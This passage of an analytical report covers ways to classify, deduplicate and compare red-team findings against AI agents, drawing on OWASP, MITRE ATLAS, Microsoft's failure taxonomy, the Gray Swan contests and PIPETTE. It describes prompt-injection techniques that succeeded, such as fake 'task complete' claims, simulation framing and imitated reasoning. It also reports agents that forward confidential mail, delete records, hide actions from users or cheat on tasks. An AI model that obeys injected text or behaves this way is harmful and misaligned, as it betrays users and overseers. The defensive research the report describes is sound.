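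The scheme also has no field for failed attempts, so completed records would show which attacks worked but not how often each one works.

### Three findings, sorted three ways

Suppose that testers find one serious failure in each of the three products sold by the email assistant's maker:

| Finding | Impact | Technique | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email assistant forwards a confidential message to a stranger | Leaked data | Instructions hidden in an email | Sends mail without approval |
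| The meeting summariser deletes another team's records | Deleted data | Instructions hidden in a shared document | Opens the company database with an administrator's key |
| The helpdesk bot shows a customer somebody else's order | Leaked data | A plain request | Opens the company database with an administrator's key |

A manager who sorts by impact will group the email assistant with the helpdesk bot, because both leaked data. That grouping makes sense for deciding whom to notify, but the leaks need different repairs, since requiring approval for outgoing mail would not fix the helpdesk bot.

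Sorting by technique groups the email assistant with the meeting summariser. This is useful to a red team because it suggests trying hidden instructions on the next product too. Both products share the model's tendency to obey text from strangers, but the company can't remove that tendency.

Sorting by weakness groups the meeting summariser with the helpdesk bot, even though the two findings differ in both technique and impact. Making each product open the database with its user's permissions would protect both. The summariser could then delete only what its user could delete, and the bot could show customers only their own orders.

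Weakness is also the hardest field to fill in, because a tester sees the technique and the impact directly but has to infer the weakness, often without access to the code. Many testers will therefore sort findings by technique or impact.

### What the main taxonomies classify

ATLAS classifies what attackers do. According to EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, it contains 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. An ATLAS code for the email leak would describe how the scammer got in, but not that the assistant could forward mail without asking.

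The best-known list of risks for language-model applications comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The list's ten categories mix attacks, weaknesses and impacts. The top three are prompt injection, an attack; sensitive information disclosure, an impact; and excessive agency, a weakness that Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* traces to giving a model too many functions, permissions or freedoms. The email leak fits all three. If one auditor files such leaks under prompt injection and another files them under disclosure, the same problem will appear as two in their combined totals.

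OWASP also has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the language-model list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the agent list covers a model that takes actions, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The email assistant fits both descriptions. Invicti, which sells security-testing software, advises companies with such products to use both lists.

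Published mappings between schemes help a little. OWASP's latest edition (2026) expanded its links to other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE, the public list of software weakness types. But a mapping can't turn an impact into a technique, because dozens of techniques can lead to a disclosure, and one injection can lead to a disclosure, a deletion or a false reply. Damianakis and Psounis found that the schemes from NIST, MITRE and OWASP have little in common beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

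Categories also change after findings have been filed under them. In OWASP's 2025 list, the code LLM08 meant weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that applications use to search documents. In the 2026 list, it means exposure of hidden context, such as a model's standing instructions. In April 2026, ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic was split into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Anyone who pools several years of findings needs to know which edition each tester used, and someone will have to reread the old records filed under a category that has since been split.

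### Microsoft's agent taxonomy as a forecast

Microsoft's taxonomy for agents classifies failure modes, the ways an agent can go wrong. The April 2025 version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27. It separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those that other AI systems have too.

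Effects have their own list, which includes denial of service and erosion of users' trust. This separates impact from failure mode, though not perfectly, because "organizational knowledge loss" is one of the 27 modes and "knowledge loss" is one of the effects.

Microsoft based the taxonomy partly on failures that had already happened. It began with its red team's tests of its own agents, had teams across the company review the results, and interviewed outside developers. But few agents were in use at the time, and Microsoft later called this version "largely forward-looking". The June 2026 revision followed a year of tests on deployed agents, so it gives some idea of how well experts can predict failures.

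The tests supported some of the predictions. Bryan and colleagues had called indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and it turned out to be the testers' most reliable way in. Memory poisoning and bypassing human approval, also on the 2025 list, both turned up often. Microsoft reports that the tests falsified other predictions, but doesn't name them in its announcement.

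The revision added seven categories. One is visual attacks on computer-use agents, which operate a screen much as a person does. An attacker can put instructions on a web page in text too small for people to read, and the agent will read and follow them. Microsoft says the 2025 version had no meaningful precedent for this.

Another is agentic supply chain compromise. Agents take in plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions written by other people. In an ordinary supply chain attack, the outside component contains malicious code. Here it may contain only a plain English sentence that changes what the agent does, so a scan for malicious code would find nothing.

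Inter-agent trust escalation can occur in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. An attacker who takes over an agent can make it claim to be a more trusted agent, or to have permissions it lacks. If the agent in charge doesn't check the claim, the attacker gains those permissions.

In goal hijacking, the attacker changes the agent's goal without fully taking over the agent, using instructions that look like part of the task. MCP and plugin abuse includes attacks in which a malicious server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one. The remaining two categories are the session contamination and the disclosure of internal details that Microsoft's testers found useful.

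Microsoft added seven categories, but not all of them cover risks it had failed to foresee. It created the goal-hijacking category because "agent compromise" had been too broad, and the MCP category because an older entry on compromised functions predated the standard. Visual attacks are a clearer example of a risk it failed to foresee.

This is a fairly weak test of forecasting. The 2025 version gave no probabilities, and its 27 categories were broad enough that most failures would fit one of them. The team that made the predictions also ran the tests and judged the results, and testers tend to find what they are looking for. Microsoft now tells red teams to treat the new categories as mandatory, so reports of those failures will probably rise even if the failures don't become more common. Reports of "agent compromise" may fall just because testers can file such failures under the new categories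 instead.

### Do different people choose the same category?

Pooling assumes that two testers would give the same finding the same label. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 findings is a case of misinformation. Each says yes to five, and three of the five are the same, so they agree on 96 findings. If they had assigned their yeses at random, they would have agreed on an average of 90.5, because nearly every answer is a no. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

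People can apply OWASP's categories fairly consistently. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), two researchers independently sorted 100 security advisories using the 2025 list and a detailed guide. Before they discussed any disagreements, their kappa was 0.76 and their Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, was 0.95. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is higher than kappa when most answers are no. In the misinformation example, AC1 would be about 0.96.

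Long lists of techniques are harder to apply. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) had two people label sentences from reports on cyberattacks. Even after they relabelled 981 sentences on which agreement had been low, their average kappa across 114 techniques was only 0.68. For 49 of the techniques, agreement was below the researchers' threshold of 0.7. ATLAS is similar to ATT&CK in structure and number of techniques, so its users may well have the same difficulty.

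Findings are sorted more consistently into narrow categories than broad ones. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models sorted attack prompts by what the attacker wanted. Agreement was at least 0.60 for specific goals such as keylogging (secretly recording what someone types) and password cracking, but only 0.37 for malware, which overlaps with many of the other categories.

Organisations with thousands of records will probably have a model sort them, and the errors can be severe. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models vote on a category for each of 6,639 recorded incidents, and people checked a sample. The models were right about 93% of the time when they chose prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they chose vector and embedding weaknesses.

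Exposure of hidden context did badly too, at 31%. The models often confused it with prompt injection. Both categories are clearly defined, but Lambros and Wilson, who lead OWASP's work on the list, think the confusion arises because many real attacks involve both. For example, an attacker may extract the hidden instructions to write a better injection. On a separate set of 46 agent incidents, the sorting reproduced just 26% of the existing labels.

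One remedy is to allow only one label per attack. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, labels each attack with its dominant mechanism, chosen from a list of 17. This makes labels easier to reproduce and totals easier to add up, but it discards information. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of attacks and found that they usually combine several techniques. A record could keep a main label for counting and the others for searching.

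All of these labellers worked from finished texts. Two red teams that attacked different products would probably agree less, because each would also have decided what to write down.

### More attacks, weaker defence

Even perfect labels leave the problem of duplicates. A study published in November 2026 suggests that duplicates can do more than inflate a total.

Developers often harden an agent by letting an automated tool attack it, collecting the attacks that work, and retraining the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collecting more attacks gives a better defence. The researchers ran two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked much stronger, succeeding on 68.75% of the tasks and collecting 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

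The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. The most successful of the three hijacked the model trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 test cases, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection in 11.

He and colleagues think the gap arose at least partly because PISmith's extra attacks were mostly rewordings. Both tools learn by trial and error, so once a trick works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat it. The features meant to encourage variety respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool met its variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable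 to others.

To test this, the researchers sorted the attacks by technique. A language model described how each successful attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software then reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring components. Another model graded how well those components explained attacks from outside the collection, and the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its score should have kept rising. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stayed flat or fell after the early stages.

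Their remedy, PIPETTE, uses the same score while the tool is still attacking. On top of the usual reward for success, the tool earns a bonus:

bonus = success (1 or 0) × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

An attack earns almost no bonus if it succeeds by rewording an old trick or if it tries a new trick and fails. PIPETTE collected 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools, and its attacks also gave the best defence. The researchers ran the comparison on two models, with two retraining methods. The table shows how many of the 40 cases ended in a hijacking under the most successful attack.

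| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but only the first row has a large gap. In the others, the two older tools differ by one or two cases. The Llama-8B rows are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because the tools found nearly the same number of attacks on that model (1,783 and 1,671). Even the first row's gap, 19 against 11, is modest evidence, because a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if the two retrained models were equally vulnerable.

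The 40 cases were also hard. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Falling for 19 of them therefore doesn't mean an agent would fall for nearly half of all attacks.

PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent, since it came first in every row. Variety may not explain all of it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them. Some of the protection from fine-tuning also came with worse performance on ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama-8B completed 29.90% of them, down from 40.21%. The researchers' own retraining method avoided this loss.

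The study gives good reason to distrust a raw count of successful attacks. It gives weaker evidence that a larger collection of attacks makes a model less safe, and PIPETTE's results suggest that a large collection does no harm if its attacks are varied.

### Exact text, similar meaning, shared technique

Whether two attacks are "the same" depends on what has to match. Suppose that four emails each make the email assistant misbehave:

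- Email A claims that the summary is finished and tells the assistant to forward the latest invoice to a stranger.
- Email B is email A in capital letters.
- Email C claims that the summary is finished and tells the assistant to delete tomorrow's meeting.
- Email D presents forwarding the invoice to the stranger as an item on the user's to-do list.

If only identical texts count as duplicates, there are four attacks. This definition is easy to apply and gives everyone the same answer, but the total means very little. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, so an attacker will never run out of new ones. Their own collection contained 444,498 distinct attack instructions after they removed exact copies, but these surely represent far fewer techniques.

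Software that compares meaning would probably group A, B and D, because all three ask for the invoice, and set C apart. It would correctly ignore the capital letters, but it would also group two different tricks together and separate two uses of the same trick.

Sorting by technique puts A, B and C together, because all three pretend that the user's task is over, and leaves D by itself. PIPETTE is based on this definition, which is the hardest to automate. Damianakis and Psounis instructed a text-comparison model to focus on how each attack was built and ignore what the attack requested. Agreement between the resulting groups and their technique labels was about halfway between chance and perfect, clearly better than the same model achieved without that instruction. PIPETTE uses language models to describe and grade techniques, so it also depends on how consistently those models do this.

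Sorting by technique is right for the developer of the underlying model, who wants varied examples for retraining. Training on ten thousand copies of email A may do nothing to prepare the model for email D. The company that sells the assistant can make a different repair, such as requiring approval before the assistant forwards mail. That would block A, B and D, whatever trick each one uses, but the assistant would still delete the meeting in response to email C.

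## Do different companies' models fail in the same ways?

Running identical text on different models makes for a clean experiment, even though identical text is a poor basis for counting attacks. A researcher can take an attack that worked on one company's model and run it unchanged on another company's model. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer.

Two public contests have produced enough attacks to test on a large scale whether different companies' models fail in the same ways. Both ran on the Gray Swan Arena, a website where the security firm Gray Swan pays people to break AI models.

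### The spring 2025 contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and the attacker had a goal that broke those rules, such as obtaining another patient's medical records. The organisers hid the models' names. An AI judge ruled on each claimed success, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that sponsored the contest.

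Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The contest's main measure is the success rate per user session, which was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones.

| Attacker's goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
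| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones for every goal with figures for both. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where indirect attacks succeeded nearly nine times as often. Participants chose their own methods, so these differences may partly come from who tried which method.

Every model failed at least once on each of the 44 goals. The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and ran it on 19 models. A single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. Many of the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, although neither model was in the contest and nobody had designed the attacks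 for them.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, co-organiser Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer from one model to another. Models from the same company, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to have similar weaknesses.

### The contest published in March 2026

The next contest tested only indirect prompt injection, and the attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operate a screen. In one, a fake marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The attack counted only if the assistant did this and its reply gave no hint that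 anything was wrong. Software checked the agent's actions in 39 of the scenarios, and an AI judge scored the reply in 34.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini in all 37.

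These figures don't measure everyday risk. Attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally surround their models, so the results describe models rather than finished products. The lower rates don't show that models had improved since 2025, because the earlier contest counted successes differently and let attackers win without hiding what they had done.

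Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and one of its models performed best. Participants saw only made-up names for the models, so they couldn't have deliberately favored Anthropic. Most models also faced similar numbers of attackers, between 130 and 160.

The models didn't all have the same weak spots. Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro was much weaker when operating a screen (16.2%) than when using tools (8.9%), and Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern at far lower rates (1.1% and 0.6%).

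Even the most robust model can often be broken by an attacker who keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model's failures were concentrated in some test cases, and that it resisted nearly every attack in others.

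### Running the same attacks on every model

Dziemian and colleagues couldn't rerun all 8,648 successful attacks on every model, so they tested transfer on a sample:

1. For each combination of model and scenario, they took up to nine different attacks that had succeeded. Where there were fewer than nine, they took what there was. This gave 2,679 attacks, of which 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Claude Opus 4.5.
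2. They ran the attacks on the 13 contest models and two more: Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning. Four models can't read images, so they faced only the 2,449 attacks that didn't involve a screen.
3. They calculated the share of attacks that worked on each model, including attacks that had originally come from that same model.
4. They then separated the results by source, to see how attacks taken from one model did on each of the others.

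The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The 2.5% overstates how well attacks transferred to Opus, because it includes 44 attacks first found against Opus itself, at least half of which worked again. Attacks first found against other models must therefore have succeeded against Opus no more than about 1.7% of the time.

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
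|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50%, when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The 44 attacks that had broken the most robust model worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen worked on Opus. The individual percentages are rough, because Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed the second time even on their original targets. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance.

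### Strong attacks or shared flaws?

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, and that many companies' models share these weaknesses. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, helped plan the analysis, but its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* treats this only as a possibility.

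The one-way pattern is weak evidence for a shared flaw, because some of it follows from arithmetic. Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 attacks on two email assistants. Five work on the strong assistant and 85 work on the weak one, matching the contest's lowest and highest rates. If four attacks work on both, then 80% of the attacks that work on the strong assistant also work on the weak one (4 of 5), but only about 5% of those that work on the weak assistant also work on the strong one (4 of 85). Any two models with different failure rates will show this asymmetry if they share any failures, whatever the cause.

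If the two assistants failed independently, an attack that beat the strong one would have only an 8.5% chance of beating the weak one. The 44 attacks on Opus transferred to every other model at a far higher rate. The models' failures clearly overlap, though this could have several causes.

One explanation is that strong attacks can beat several models even when the models' faults are unrelated, and only a strong attack could break Opus. Attacks on weak models didn't have to be strong, and once a simple trick has worked on Qwen, a participant has little reason to look for a better one.

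The scenarios were selected too. Opus failed in only about a third of them, so the 44 attacks that broke it come from scenarios that were hard even for the most robust model, and probably for other models as well. Many of the attacks that broke Qwen come from scenarios in which nobody broke Opus. It would be fairer to compare attacks that broke each model within the same scenario, but Dziemian and colleagues don't report that comparison.

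Participants also reused attacks that had succeeded against one model on others, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may inflate measured transfer. They removed identical attacks only within the same model and scenario, so a text that had beaten three models could enter the sample three times, already known to work on all three. The 50 most active participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity.

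If models shared particular flaws, closely related models should be vulnerable to the same attacks more often than their general robustness predicts. The 2025 contest suggests this, since models from the same company had similar weaknesses. The later results are less clear. Attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model that beat Claude Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. This might be because the two models are related, but attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the same family, did not exceed 10%. Sonnet was also more robust than Haiku, so the result could be explained equally well if the attacks that beat Sonnet were stronger.

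The contests show that an attack that works on a very robust model also threatens nearly every other company's models, but they don't yet show that a single underlying flaw is the cause. Neither contest tested this by having several companies correct the suspected flaw and rerun the same attacks.

### One attack family, nine models

Some attacks worked in many scenarios as well as on many models. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues used software to link successful attacks that were very similar in meaning. They kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios, which left five families.

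The largest group contains 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They present the conversation as a simulation and the attacker's instructions as its controls, so that the model gives those instructions more authority than text in an email or web page should have.

One participant wrote all 63, so the spread across 21 scenarios partly reflects one person reusing a template that worked. That doesn't explain why the template worked on nine models. It may have failed on the other models, or the participant may not have tried it on them.

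A smaller family, with 19 attacks in three scenarios, is better evidence that different attackers found the same weakness, because nine participants contributed to it. It also succeeded against nine models. These attacks start with harmless content, such as a job application, before giving the malicious instructions. The nine participants may have had the idea separately or read about it in the same place. The five families together contain just 117 attacks, so most successful attacks belonged to none of them.

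The 2025 contest also produced an attack template that could be reused by changing only the harmful request. It worked for 58% of the goals on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also worked on two other companies' models, though less often, succeeding for 33% of the goals on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Attackers in both contests also succeeded with a more general trick, writing text that imitated the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already considered the request and approved it. In the 2026 results, this was the most successful strategy that Dziemian and colleagues identified, with a rate of 4.3%. It ranked among the top three against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. Fake formatting, which makes a stranger's text look like a separate part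 of the conversation, worked particularly well on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while the open-weight models were more vulnerable to other tricks.

The kind of task mattered more. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one of the three kinds of agent. A trick that works on a coding agent may therefore do badly on an email assistant, even if both run on the same model.

### The same wrong answers

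Researchers worried about systems failing together long before these contests. They use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organisations making decisions with the same algorithm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reviews this work, most of which concerns hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that monoculture can hurt employers. In 2022, Creel and Hellman raised concerns about applicants whom every employer rejects. But Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that applicants may benefit on average, because those who receive offers have more choice.

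Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several of them. One study compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a comparison of 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

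Random choice is a low bar, however, because some of the agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

Common origins explain part of the rest. Among the 349 models, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared basic architecture by about 8. Accuracy also mattered, especially among the 71 models. Two of those models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer an estimated 74% of the time when both erred. Sharing a developer would add only 2 points. If this holds for newer models, a buyer who picks the two best models from different companies may get less variety than expected.

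Models with different names and developers can make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that connects the two models.

The researchers also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would get none, so the joint-failure ratio is about 60. Part of this gap is reasonable, since some applicants were a poor fit for the job.

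A model can do well on exams and still be vulnerable to attack, or the reverse. The findings about exam answers matter for red teaming mainly because contests and benchmarks often use a model as the judge. When one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A judge susceptible to the same attack as the model under test might similarly miss a failure. Checking the agent's actions with ordinary software, as the 2026 contest did in most scenarios, reduces this risk.

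### Ten minutes for one system, seven hours for another

Models from different companies may fall to the same attacks, but some are much harder to break than others. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested.

A "universal" jailbreak here is one that works on many kinds of harmful request to one system, not necessarily on every system. Each company's model may therefore have had its own weakness, and the institute's result can't show how often the weaknesses were the same.

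The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a public jailbreak and apply it to the earlier system. Experts spent more than 7 hours on the later system and had to invent a new jailbreak. Both jailbreaks extracted answers to requests about biological misuse. The comparison shows that much better protection was possible, but two selected systems don't establish a trend across the market.

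Davies (2025), who leads the institute's jailbreaking work, gives more of its attack times in *State of Jailbreaks*. He calls time a "pretty rough metric". Attack time depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and he notes that his team's methods have improved as defences have.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
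| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Different topics on the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

The differences between topics were as large as those between companies. Developers often add a separate monitoring model to detect one type of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but it doesn't cover other requests. UK AISI adds that topics with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a filter can block more requests without annoying honest users. A company could therefore accurately report impressive results for biology even if someone else breaks the same model on another topic within minutes.

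Open-weight models were even harder to protect. Anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals and turn off any extra monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. According to a summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some poorly defended closed systems were about as easy to break, so keeping a model closed lets its developer protect it but isn't enough by itself.

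### Capability is a poor guide to robustness

In both contests, models' results were only weakly linked to their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. This suggests that more capable models aren't much better at recognising attacks.

In the 2026 contest, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, which means that GPQA score accounts for about 10% of the variation in attack success between models. A correlation of −1 would mean that attack success fell in exact proportion as GPQA score rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. UK AISI and Davies report nearly the same share for capability, 9.7%, but their figure comes from the 2025 contest's data, so the three sources contain only two sets of evidence.

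The 2026 correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only 13 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so more capable models could have a fairly strong tendency to be more robust, or a slight tendency to be less robust.

Comparisons between individual models are better evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In the 2025 contest, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates falling from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. But companies may well give their best models more safety training, which would produce the same order even if capability itself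 had no effect.

Extra reasoning had little effect on models' resistance to attack in the few cases where researchers could test it. Of the attacks transferred to Kimi K2, 30% succeeded when it used step-by-step reasoning and 35% when it didn't. In the 2025 contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, and more reasoning time made almost no difference for o3-mini.

Davies attributes the large gains to deliberate investment, such as separate monitoring models and extra training against attacks. This explanation fits the differences between topics particularly well, because the same model, with the same capabilities, was much harder to break on the topics where its developer had concentrated its defences.

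### The gaps in 2026

The gaps were still there in July 2026, when the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The group broke known jailbreaks into parts, built software that combined those parts in new ways, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cyberattacks. It then estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

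Finding an attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The group found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers already defended against. This suggests that the weaker models' failures had much in common, and that the stronger models resisted attack better because their developers had already dealt with these weaknesses.

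The two models that held up had resisted one set of attacks, and FAR.AI doesn't call them secure. According to Penligent, a security vendor's blog, OpenAI's safety documentation reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release. UK AISI had unusually extensive access, including inside information, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the problems before FAR.AI's test. Still, UK AISI's skilled team found jailbreaks that FAR.AI's large automated search did not.

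The institute got a similar result for the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that its researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In February 2026, UK AISI also announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As attackers automate more of the work, hours of expert time will become a less useful measure of a system's defenses.

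The most recent broad comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the firm's tests that covered 78 models by early December 2026. In a contest of 24 models from 16 to 27 November, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That range is wider than in the contest published in March, but the two contests used different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the gap had grown, only that it clearly hadn't closed.

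The tracker also runs fixed sets of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them:

| Model | Chemical: broken in one attempt | Biological: broken in one attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
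| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's two models did better than Google's on all three measures, but knowing which company made a model only roughly predicts how it will behave. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, is dated six days before Neon in the tracker and cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon.

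## When can results from different tests be compared or added up?

The same product can have an attack success rate of 5% in one test and 64% in another without either team making a mistake. The rate depends on the product, but also on what the testers counted as a success, what they tried to make the product do, and how many attempts they had. Anyone who puts the results of several audits in one table needs to know which differences come from the products and which from the tests.

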